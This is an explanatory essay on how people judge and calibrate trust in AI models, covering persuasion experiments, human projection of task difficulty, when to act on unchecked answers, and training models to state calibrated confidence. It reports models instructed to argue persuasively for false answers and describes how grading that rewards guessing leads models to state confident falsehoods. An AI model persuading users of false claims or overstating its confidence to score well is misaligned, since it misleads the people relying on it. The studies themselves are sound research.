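People who stop relying on a model after several errors might feel that an adviser has let them down, or they might just learn that its answers are unreliable, as they would with a faulty thermometer. To find out how much the conversation matters, Jones and colleagues gave some of the 420 students in their third experiment a hint that stated an answer without any reasons.

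The researchers also assigned feedback at random. They made persuasion harder by choosing a final question that the participant had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and having the adviser always argue for the wrong answer. The table shows how many people gave up their correct answer.

| | Adviser always right before | Adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
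| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

When participants received feedback, a good record made both conversations and hints more influential. In conversation, the odds that a participant adopted the answer were about eight times higher if the adviser had always been right than if it had always been wrong. For hints, they were about five times higher, and that difference could easily be due to chance. This supports the simpler explanation that people learn how valid the cue is, and that conversation separately makes any answer more persuasive. But the change in participants' confidence, a secondary measure, suggested that a good record helped more in conversation, so the experiment doesn't settle the question.

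Feedback did not protect people from wrong advice when the adviser had a good record. After seeing it give four right answers, 67% abandoned a correct answer they had been almost certain of, compared with 38% of those who had no feedback. They had good reason to defer, because the feedback had also shown them that two of their own four confident answers were wrong.

### Models and people as advisers

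The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Some of the 386 participants, all American adults recruited online, played the adviser. The others received feedback, and their adviser had been right in either all four earlier conversations or half of them. In the final conversation, the adviser disagreed with the participant and argued for the right answer about half the time.

| Adopted the final answer of | Always right before | Right half the time before |
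|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 55% |
| A human adviser | 51% | 45% |

GPT-5's record made a large difference, while a person's record had no detectable effect, even though the two were equally good evidence. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may think of a model as more consistent than a person, so its past behaviour seems a better guide to what it will do next. Participants were told only that they were talking to "an advisor", but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 recognised it as an AI.

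Another explanation is that the human advisers' false statements weakened the effect of their past accuracy. The advisers had to defend assigned answers on subjects they often knew little about. Even when the assigned answer was right, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One claimed that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". A listener who hears a right answer defended this way may well put it down to luck.

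GPT-5 was persuasive before it had any track record. When it disagreed with participants in the first conversation, it persuaded them 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisers. After a run of right answers, its rate rose only to 90%, an increase that could be due to chance. A comparison that better matched the share of true positions suggested a real increase, from 74% to 90%, but the researchers had not planned that comparison. They conclude that trust in language models mostly starts high and falls when people see errors. Whether this initial trust is reasonable depends on how often the model is right.

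### When people resist false claims

People were better at resisting false claims on questions they were confident about. Jones and colleagues combined the first and final conversations from all four experiments, leaving out those in which the adviser's record could have influenced the comparison. When participants had been 50% confident in their answer, the models were about as persuasive when arguing for false claims as for true ones. When participants had been 90% confident, the models were about 17 percentage points more persuasive when arguing for true claims.

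Most of this advantage came from people who already knew the right answer. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the estimated chance that a model would talk them out of it fell from 82% to 60%. For people with a wrong answer, the estimated chance that a model would correct them fell only from 83% to 77% over the same range of confidence.

This protection depended on discussion. In the opening rounds of the third experiment, participants without feedback adopted 81% of true answers and 48% of false ones after the model disagreed with them in a conversation. With bare hints, they adopted 25% of true answers and 32% of false ones. Arguments for a false answer may have to include claims that a knowledgeable person can recognise as wrong.

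But people who resisted false claims early on did not rely less on the model later. They seem to have trusted their own answers, but not enough to conclude that the model was unreliable. This may be the most worrying finding for everyday use, because users can notice several errors and still accept the model's next answer on a subject they know less well.

People who rated themselves as experts in a subject got more questions right, but they were not measurably harder to persuade either. People who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

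Backing down was a much stronger sign that a model's answer was false. Across the experiments, models backed down in 8% of the conversations in which they argued for a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they argued for a true one. All of these cases came from GPT-4.5. GPT-5 never backed down in 702 conversations, partly because the researchers had removed the questions on which GPT-4.5 most often did. But GPT-4.5 had sometimes backed down on the remaining questions too, so users who had learned to watch for this sign might not have been able to rely on it with GPT-5.

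The percentages in these experiments don't show how often ordinary assistants mislead people. The researchers assigned the models their positions and told them to be persuasive, whereas an everyday assistant usually makes mistakes without trying to defend them. The first three experiments used students at one American university, and nobody earned money for being right. Five short conversations may not reflect months of use, and GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are no longer current. The effect of feedback is better supported than any single percentage, because it appeared both when comparing the first two experiments and under random assignment in the third.

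### Why success on hard problems is good evidence about people

People also use success on one task to predict success on another. An employer who learns that an applicant has a mathematics degree doesn't usually ask whether the applicant can add. This is sensible because people generally learn hard skills by building on easier ones, so someone who has learned calculus has usually learned to add first.

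Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, formalise this reasoning with a model from educational testing. Each person has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success p rises with ability and falls with difficulty. A common version is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Suppose a strong student has an ability of 2 and a weak student an ability of 0. Their chances of success on an easy and a hard task would be:

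| | Strong student | Weak student |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task (δ = −1) | 95% | 73% |
| Hard task (δ = 2) | 50% | 12% |

A success on the hard task favours the strong student by a likelihood ratio of about 4.2 to 1, compared with 1.3 to 1 for a success on the easy task. A failure on the easy task favours the weak student by about 5.7 to 1, compared with 1.8 to 1 for a failure on the hard task. Successes on hard tasks and failures on easy ones are therefore the most informative results.

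The argument assumes that strong and weak students find the same tasks hard. Language models learn differently from people, and the order of difficulty may be different for them. ChatGPT, for example, passed an exam from a business degree but miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". It would be reasonable to doubt the exam result of a person who made that mistake, but the mistake was much weaker evidence about ChatGPT's ability to do anything except count letters.

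### Expecting models to find the same things hard

Dreyfuss and Raux call the tendency to judge an AI by human standards of difficulty "human projection". They describe it with a weighted average:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

When λ is 0, people correctly judge which tasks are hard for the AI, and when it is 1, they assume that exactly the same tasks are hard for the AI as for people.

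To test this, the researchers collected 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. In August 2023, ChatGPT solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average person. Whether it solved a problem had no measurable relationship with how hard people found that problem. Another 911 participants then predicted ChatGPT's results. They expected it to do worse on problems that people find harder, but the decline they expected was about half as steep as the one a separate group expected for another person. They also lost more confidence in it after it failed an easy problem and gained more after it solved a hard one, although neither result was especially informative.

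This can lead people to give a model the wrong tasks. In another experiment, 117 people repeatedly chose a person or an AI to solve a problem, then saw whether the choice succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best plan was to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. On a final set of ten easy and ten hard problems, that plan would give about 14.4 correct answers, against 13.2 from the AI alone and 10.1 from people alone.

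After 60 choices with feedback, 55% of participants who saw a humanlike AI, with a name and text that appeared as if someone were typing it, found the best plan. Another 34% gave the AI everything. Among those who saw the same AI presented as a "black box", 73% found the best plan and 15% gave it everything. Most people can therefore learn an uneven pattern with enough feedback, but a humanlike appearance seems to make this harder. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

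Projection can also make people trust a model too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents mistakes by Dewey, a parenting-advice chatbot. All of these answers were useless, but some were more understandable than others. If a parent asked which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat would be an understandable mistake, while advice on baby food would not. Of the parents who saw the less understandable mistakes, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so some of the parents put off by a strange mistake might have benefited from using it.

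### Generalising from one answer to another

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied the same kind of inference across 79 sets of questions, on subjects from law to logic puzzles. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments.

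For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing how a model answered one didn't change people's estimate of whether it would get the other right. People seem to divide a model's abilities into subjects, much as they would a person's. A right answer about a television comedy had little effect on expectations about arithmetic, but a wrong answer in chemistry lowered expectations about metabolism. Wrong answers changed people's estimates more often than right ones did.

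Such generalisations could make a more capable model perform worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user relies on it for nothing else. A more capable model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who sees it solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all three. If the three kinds of problem are equally common, the more capable model will be wrong a third of the time, while the weaker one is never wrong on the arithmetic it is given.

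The evidence that this happened with real models is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. Vafa and colleagues trained a small program to predict people's beliefs, then scored how well those beliefs matched the results of eight models. GPT-4 scored best when right and wrong answers counted equally. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much as right ones, it scored worst, at 0.379, but the top model, the much less capable Alpaca, scored only 0.392.

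With that weighting, the score almost entirely measures how much people doubted the answers that turned out to be wrong. The figures imply that people gave GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong, only slightly more than the 61% or so they gave Alpaca. The score also doesn't account for how many questions each model got wrong, so it doesn't show that users would encounter more errors with GPT-4. The more useful finding is that people were poor at anticipating the errors of all eight models.

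### Do people mind errors on easy tasks?

The results of a newer experiment partly conflict with those of Dreyfuss and Raux. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool making ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

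People who had seen more errors bid less. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. But bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance. On a separate survey question, people's confidence did fall slightly more after errors on easy diagrams.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept an unusual pattern of ability if it is clear. People use calculators, for example, even though calculators can't write letters. In their experiment, participants saw simple and complex diagrams in order and received a summary of the errors, so the pattern was fairly easy to notice. Chatbot users rarely get such an orderly demonstration. We also can't tell from average bids whether participants learned which diagrams the tool would get wrong, which they would need to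 know to use it well.

The bids changed little with the tool's record. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the demonstrated rate would have valued it at 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, but the actual bids differed by only 6 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do so, but they also seem to have given a clear record too little weight.

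### Are current models still uneven?

The models in the 2024 studies are now old, and many of their weaknesses have disappeared. The review *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives the example of GAIA, a set of questions that people find conceptually simple. In 2023, people answered 92% of them correctly and GPT-4 with plugins only 15%, but the gap has since shrunk. The review concludes that people still have an advantage in some areas, such as physical tasks and learning from few examples, but that it is shrinking from one test to the next.

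In 2026, leading models still did much worse than people on some visual tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on 85 visual problems, such as counting tangled loops or separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which did very well on tests of reasoning and programming, solved 3.5%. Few people would expect a system that writes complex programs to have trouble counting shapes. The problems cover a narrow range of skills, however, and newer models may do better.

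The models also tended to succeed on different problems. Someone who learns that one model can do something therefore can't safely assume that another can do it too, even if the two have similar overall scores.

Human difficulty is sometimes a useful guide to model difficulty. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the results of scientific experiments and were right more often when human experts had judged the results easier to predict. The experts' ratings were more useful than the models' own confidence, which did not distinguish right predictions from wrong ones. Projecting human difficulty onto models may therefore work reasonably well where a task is hard for both for the same reason, such as a lack of evidence about the outcome. It fails where the difficulty is particular to people or to models, such as when it comes from how a model processes images.

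A model that has been accurate on one task may be inaccurate on another, even in the same subject. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's accuracy varied widely between prediction tasks based on the same dataset, and that expertise in a subject did not explain the differences. If this holds more generally, a lawyer who has checked a model's summaries of twenty contracts has good evidence about its summaries but much weaker evidence about whether it can calculate the deadlines in those contracts.

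*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that the kind of failure matters as well as the number, because people find it hard to work with a system whose mistakes they can't anticipate. A person can learn to double-check a colleague who is careless with dates. Users can do the same with a model only if its weaknesses stay the same long enough to learn, but a company can replace the model at any time. The user's record of past answers is then a record of the old model, and the new one may be better at some of the same tasks and worse at others.

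## Whether to trust by default when models are mostly right

Most of the cues examined so far do little to separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones, so a user might reasonably stop looking for them. If the model is right far more often than the user or anyone else the user could ask, believing every answer may be the best rule available. This rule also seems ecologically rational, since it fits an environment where nearly all the answers are right.

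In two of the experiments described earlier, people would have done slightly better by always adopting the model's answer. Those models were weak by current standards, so the case for deferring to a good current model should be stronger.

### When to act on an unchecked answer

Let p be the chance that an answer is right, b the gain from acting on it if it is right, and c the loss if it is wrong. If doing nothing counts as zero, acting on the answer brings an average return of

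pb − (1 − p)c

This is positive when

p > c / (b + c)

Whether to trust a mostly right model by default depends on the stakes. Someone choosing a film loses about as much from a bad suggestion as they gain from a good one, so any model that is right more than half the time is good enough. If a mistake does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, the model must be right more than 90% of the time, and if it does 99 times as much harm, more than 99%. A model with 95% accuracy is good enough in the first two cases but not the third.

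Someone who has to answer, such as a student taking a quiz, should follow whichever is more likely to be right, the model or their own judgment. When the two disagree, they should go by the model's accuracy on such disagreements, which is lower than its overall accuracy. If a model is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, the student is right on 70%, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on 34% of questions and the model will be right on 79% of those. The student should still defer to the model, but someone who is free to wait and needs to be 90% sure before acting should not act on an answer that is 79% likely to be right.

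People can also check before they act. If a reliable check takes effort k, checking is better than acting blindly when k is less than (1 − p)c, the average loss from errors.

### What a cue adds to a high base rate

A valid cue can improve on the base rate as an estimate of whether a particular answer is right, so the objection is wrong to rely on the base rate alone. Take 1,000 answers from a model that is right 95% of the time, and a cue that accompanies 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The cue appears with 760 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so an answer that has it is right 97.4% of the time. Of the 220 answers without it, 190 are right, or 86.4%. A user who acts only on answers that are at least 90% likely to be right should therefore act on those with the cue and hold back on the others, even though the model's overall accuracy is above 90%.

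The table compares four rules for this user, scoring each right answer +1, each mistake −9 and each check −0.5.

| Rule | Return from 1,000 answers |
|---|---|
| Check every answer | 450 |
| Act on every answer | 500 |
| Act only on answers with the cue | 580 |
| Act on answers with the cue, check the rest | 660 |

Trusting by default does better here than checking everything, so the objection is right about blanket suspicion. But trusting by default does worse than either rule that uses the cue.

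With these numbers, the advantage exists only if the loss from a mistake is between about 6 and 38 times the gain from a right answer. Below that range the user should act on the answer regardless of the cue, and above it the user should never act without checking. The range is higher for a more accurate model. At 99.5% accuracy, the same cue separates answers that are right 99.7% of the time from answers that are right 98.5% of the time, which matters only if the loss from a mistake is at least 66 times the gain. A user of such a model could ignore the cue for everyday questions without losing anything.

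The cue also has to separate right answers from wrong ones well. In an earlier example, 98% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones had a confident tone after training. Refusing the few answers without that tone would raise the return in the table only from 500 to 503.5. When training has weakened the cues this much, a reader who has only the text of an answer can hardly do better than trust by default, and the objection is then essentially correct.

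### Accuracy depends on the task

All this assumes that the user knows the base rate. In physics, it can be very high. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents (language models that can search the web and run programs) 50 unpublished research calculations that would each typically take a world expert up to a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3. The problems ranged so widely that the researchers doubt any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. Most people with such a problem have no better source.

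The other agents in the same test scored lower, some much lower, so a user who hears that "AI can do physics" learns little about any particular model. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46 of the 50 problems, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 27 and GLM 5.3 just 21. Someone who read about Astra's score and then trusted GLM on these problems would accept more wrong answers than right ones. Even Astra's score leaves some doubt about whether it meets a 90% threshold, because each agent tried each problem only once. With 49 successes in 50 attempts, its true accuracy on similar problems could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to nearly 100%.

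Easier questions don't guarantee higher accuracy. GPT-6 Astra scored 90.4% overall on *Physics* (2025), a collection of university-level problems, with 94.1% in atomic physics and 80.4% in optics. The tests differ in more than difficulty, and Chandra and colleagues mention evidence that some physics tests grade answers inaccurately, so the gap between 98% and 90% may not be real. But a user who trusts a model by default only when its accuracy is at least 90% would still have to trust it in atomic physics and not in optics.

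In medicine, the comparison with people matters more than the threshold. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft AI announced results for MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system it tested on simulated cases. Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe the procedure in *SDBench*. The system starts with a short summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders tests until it commits to an answer. A second program replies from the full case record and makes up a realistic result for any test the record doesn't contain. A third scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 and counts 4 or 5 as correct.

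According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians got 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

A system that is wrong on 17% of difficult cases is not safe to act on unchecked if a mistaken treatment could kill someone. But a sick patient still needs a diagnosis, and a source that is right 83% of the time is much better than one that is right 36% of the time. This comparison is the strongest current evidence for the objection, but it is somewhat weaker than the scores suggest, because the physicians worked alone and a patient with a puzzling illness would usually see several specialists. The simulation also didn't measure whether patients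 got better.

Chatbots sometimes give wrong or outdated answers about how to vote, a task where many people would expect them to do well because the questions are short and have official answers. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good ran before the American midterm elections. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into, for example, missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

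McQue's NPR story *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) includes Anthropic's response that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit says it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Either way, voting rules differ between states and thousands of local jurisdictions and change with every election, according to States United's *AI and Elections*. A model can therefore give an answer that was right two years ago, or is right in the next county, and the wording may not look odd.

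Published error rates also depend on what counts as an error. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Gardner puts the rate of clear factual errors at 5.1% across all the questions in the October sample. The two studies used different questions and chatbots, but the gap is so large that they probably also counted errors differently. Users will therefore often have only a rough base rate to put into the formula.

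A rough estimate of how often a model's answers mislead voters is enough to decide whether to check them. Suppose a voter would give up 100 minutes to avoid losing their vote, and reading the election office's website takes three. A 5.9% chance of being misled into losing the vote is then equivalent to losing 5.9 minutes on average. That is more than the three minutes needed to check, so the voter should check, even though about 94% of the answers would do no such harm.

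### When the model is more accurate than its checker

To learn a base rate, someone has to know which answers were right, and in the physics test the graders were sometimes mistaken. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions, and Astra's answer was correct in every one of these cases.

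People who check a model against their own answers can underestimate it if they are wrong more often than it is. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time and its checker 90%, their mistakes are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. They will disagree on 11.8% of questions, and the model will be right in 83% of those disagreements. If the checker counts every disagreement as the model's mistake, the model will seem only 88% accurate. The checker will also barely notice if the model improves, because its apparent accuracy can't rise above 90%.

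An unreliable checker can also misjudge how useful a cue is. The cue in the worked example accompanies 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so its likelihood ratio is 2. But most of the answers the checker marks wrong are really right, so the checker will find the cue in 73% of them, compared with 80% of the answers marked right. The likelihood ratio will then appear to be only 1.09, and the checker could discard a useful cue even while following the evidence.

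Reviewing the disagreements between the model and the answer key, as Chandra and colleagues did, corrects most of this. But the review can raise the model's score and not lower it, because nobody rechecks mistakes that the model and the key share. Some of the physicists had used AI tools to help solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes a little more likely. The review also doesn't work as a check if the reviewer defers to the model every time they disagree.

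Confirming an answer can take less skill than finding it. Someone who can't solve an equation may still be able to plug in a proposed solution and see whether the two sides match. Similarly, the voter can check an answer against the election office's website without knowing any election law.

People who trust by default and never check answers also get no feedback. They won't notice when an update makes the model worse at something, or when their questions have drifted from atomic physics to optics. They could detect such changes by occasionally checking randomly chosen answers. For a model with 95% accuracy, a hundred such checks would usually give an estimate within about four percentage points of its true accuracy. The answers have to be chosen at random because checking only the suspicious ones would make the model look worse than it is.

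### Trusting too little

People can also lose by trusting a model less than its accuracy warrants. The user in the worked example would give up a return of 500 by ignoring the model. Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people reject an algorithm's advice in favour of a worse source, often after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. A model that is right 95% of the time has a 64% chance of making at least one mistake in 20 answers, so a user who gave up at the first error would probably stop using a good model within a few weeks. The parents who were put off by one of the parenting chatbot's strange mistakes may have reacted this way.

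The opposite tendency is algorithm appreciation, which means preferring an algorithm's judgment because it seems more accurate or impartial than a person's. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research that found both tendencies. People often marked down writing and news when they thought AI was involved, but relied on AI or even preferred it for decisions, particularly if they considered it more capable. Trust in language models seems to start high and fall when people see errors, as the experiments on track records found.

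How much people trust AI may also depend on how much they trust other people. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, asked 55 Colombian students whom they would turn to in 30 situations, such as finding out when the light bulb was invented or wanting revenge on someone. The students chose an adult 35% of the time, an AI such as ChatGPT 28% and a peer 25%, with voice assistants and priests making up the rest. For factual questions, AI was the most common choice. Students who trusted priests, peers and adults less tended to choose AI more often, which the researchers call "deferred trust".

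The evidence for that last link is thin. The researchers looked at three situations in which students preferred AI, and their statistical models predicted who would choose it with an AUC of only 0.54 to 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. Still, the link makes sense if people decide whom to ask by comparing sources. Someone who thinks badly of the available people has more reason to ask a model, and may be right to do so if those people are unreliable. But the user's opinion of other people doesn't affect the model's accuracy, so it isn't evidence about the model.

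Nahar and colleagues tested whether a label saying who wrote something affects how well people judge it. They asked 505 American adults to rate how logical 32 comments on news stories were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. Every comment came from a person with AI assistance, but the labels varied between groups.

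| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Sound comments got similar ratings under every label, averaging 3.84, so the AI label didn't make people harsher towards good arguments, as it would have if they were simply averse to AI. The human labels made people more lenient towards bad arguments. People in the two human-label groups also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they read less carefully. People who saw no label were as strict as those who saw "AI", which is odd because most readers would presumably assume that a person wrote an unlabelled comment. Until someone explains this, it is hard to predict how large the effect would be in other settings.

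People can spot a fallacy from the text alone, but most questions they ask chatbots require facts they don't have. In the experiments on flattery, people trusted a reply less when it was labeled as AI, but it changed their minds just as much as it did without the label. So a label might affect what people say about a source more than what they do.

How much an AI label should affect readers' trust depends on the task and on who else might have written the answer. Most readers should trust a physics research calculation labeled "GPT-6 Astra" more than one from an unknown physicist. But they should trust the election office over a source labeled "chatbot" for a voter registration deadline.

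## Training models so that stated confidence matches accuracy

If users knew how likely each answer was to be right, they could decide whether the stakes allowed them to act on it or required them to check it first. Some training methods teach language models to state this likelihood fairly accurately. The usual ways of grading models discourage this, because they give credit for a lucky guess but none for admitting doubt.

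### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Most tests do not discourage guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a chance p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than declining whenever p is above zero, even for a birthday, where a random date has about a 1 in 365 chance. The score also does not depend on how sure an answer sounds. "Certainly 1912" and "possibly 1912" both earn a point if 1912 is right, so these tests do not reward a model for matching its confidence to its accuracy.

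Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its grading instructions, that reply could still score lower than a passable answer containing invented facts.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, many of them obscure.

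| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini is slightly better than GPT-5-thinking-mini by accuracy alone, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. When o4-mini gave a specific answer, it was right 24% of the time, compared with 46% (22 out of 48) for GPT-5-thinking-mini. Deducting a twentieth of a point for each error would reverse the ranking.

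Models start out better calibrated. In OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, reproduced by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-4's internal probabilities matched its accuracy well after pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning. But even a well-calibrated model can state falsehoods. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it may sensibly spread its probability over the whole year, but its answer will still be a single date. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplified assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Later training has to teach it to decline or express uncertainty.

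### Charging for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to deduct points for errors. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)L

This is positive when p > L/(1 + L). To make answering pay only when the chance of being right exceeds a threshold t, the penalty must therefore be

L = t / (1 − t)

A confidence threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, 75% requires 3 and 90% requires 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.) With a penalty of 3, a model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2. A user makes the same calculation when deciding whether to act on an unchecked answer, with the harm from a mistake in place of the penalty.

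Some school examinations have long deducted marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the question given to a model should include the penalty, because the harm from an error varies. A wrong acronym usually matters less than a wrong weight limit for a lift. Without a stated penalty, a cautious model will do well under one scoring system and badly under another. Stating it lets the same model guess in a quiz and decline to answer when an error would do serious harm.

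Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on four models with the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice, compares its answers and declines if they disagree. The table shows the results without and with the safeguard when the questions did not mention scoring. The rates of wrong and declined answers are calculated from the published scores.

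| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The safeguard removed a third of Claude's wrong answers and about two-thirds of the other models', but it lowered the accuracy of all four. A developer who wanted the highest accuracy score would therefore leave it out. When the questions stated a penalty, the safeguard improved every model's score.

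The models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points and no safeguard, all four scored below zero, so declining every question would have scored higher. The researchers used default settings and did not intend to rank the models, all of which now have successors.

The experiment shows which scoring systems favour a safeguard. It seems plausible that developers would train more cautious models if the popular tests changed, since they use those tests to choose between models, but the experiment doesn't show this. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering.

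A penalty also only sorts answers into those worth giving and those not. With a threshold of 75%, a user can't tell an answer that is 76% likely to be right from one that is 99% likely, so someone with more at stake needs the model to state a probability.

### How to score a stated probability

Asking for a probability is useful only if the model scores best by stating the true one. Statisticians call a scoring method with this property a proper scoring rule. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference that *ConfidenceBench* used to grade models. If q is the stated probability and a is the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), then

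Brier score = (q − a)²

Lower scores are better. The table shows the average score for different stated probabilities when an answer has a 70% chance of being right, alongside the average under a rule that uses the difference without squaring it.

| Stated probability | Average Brier score | Average plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 95% | 0.27 | 0.32 |
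| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The Brier score is best at the true figure of 70%. The plain difference is best at 100%, so a model trained on it would learn to exaggerate. Squaring prevents this because it punishes large misses much more heavily than small ones. If the true chance is p, the average Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The model can't change the first part by stating a different probability, and the second part is zero only when q equals p.

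Another proper scoring rule uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Pretraining applies this rule to each next-word prediction, which helps explain why models are often well calibrated before later training.

### Training with the Brier score

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the Brier score to train a reasoning model. The model works through a question, gives an answer, analyses how uncertain the answer is and then states a probability. An ordinary correctness reward gives it 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues subtract the Brier score from that:

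reward = a − (q − a)²

A right answer stated with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong one loses 0.81 with 90% confidence but only 0.01 with 10%.

The correctness term is necessary because a model trained on the Brier score alone could get a perfect score by giving deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence. The combined reward for that strategy is zero. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, the average reward is p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

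Some proper scoring rules don't work here. If the logarithmic rule replaced the Brier score, an answer with a 30% chance of being right, given with 30% confidence, would earn about −0.31 on average. The model would score higher by stating 0% confidence in an answer certain to be wrong, which earns zero.

Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They tested it on similar questions and on six other sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. The table compares their reward with a reward for correctness alone. A lower calibration error is better, and an AUC of 0.5 means that confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

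| | Before this training | Correctness reward | Correctness and Brier reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Similar questions** | | | |
| Accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| **Six other sets** | | | |
| Accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

After training for correctness alone, the model's stated confidence contained no information about which answers were right. Adding the Brier score to the training objective made the stated confidence informative, with almost no loss of accuracy.

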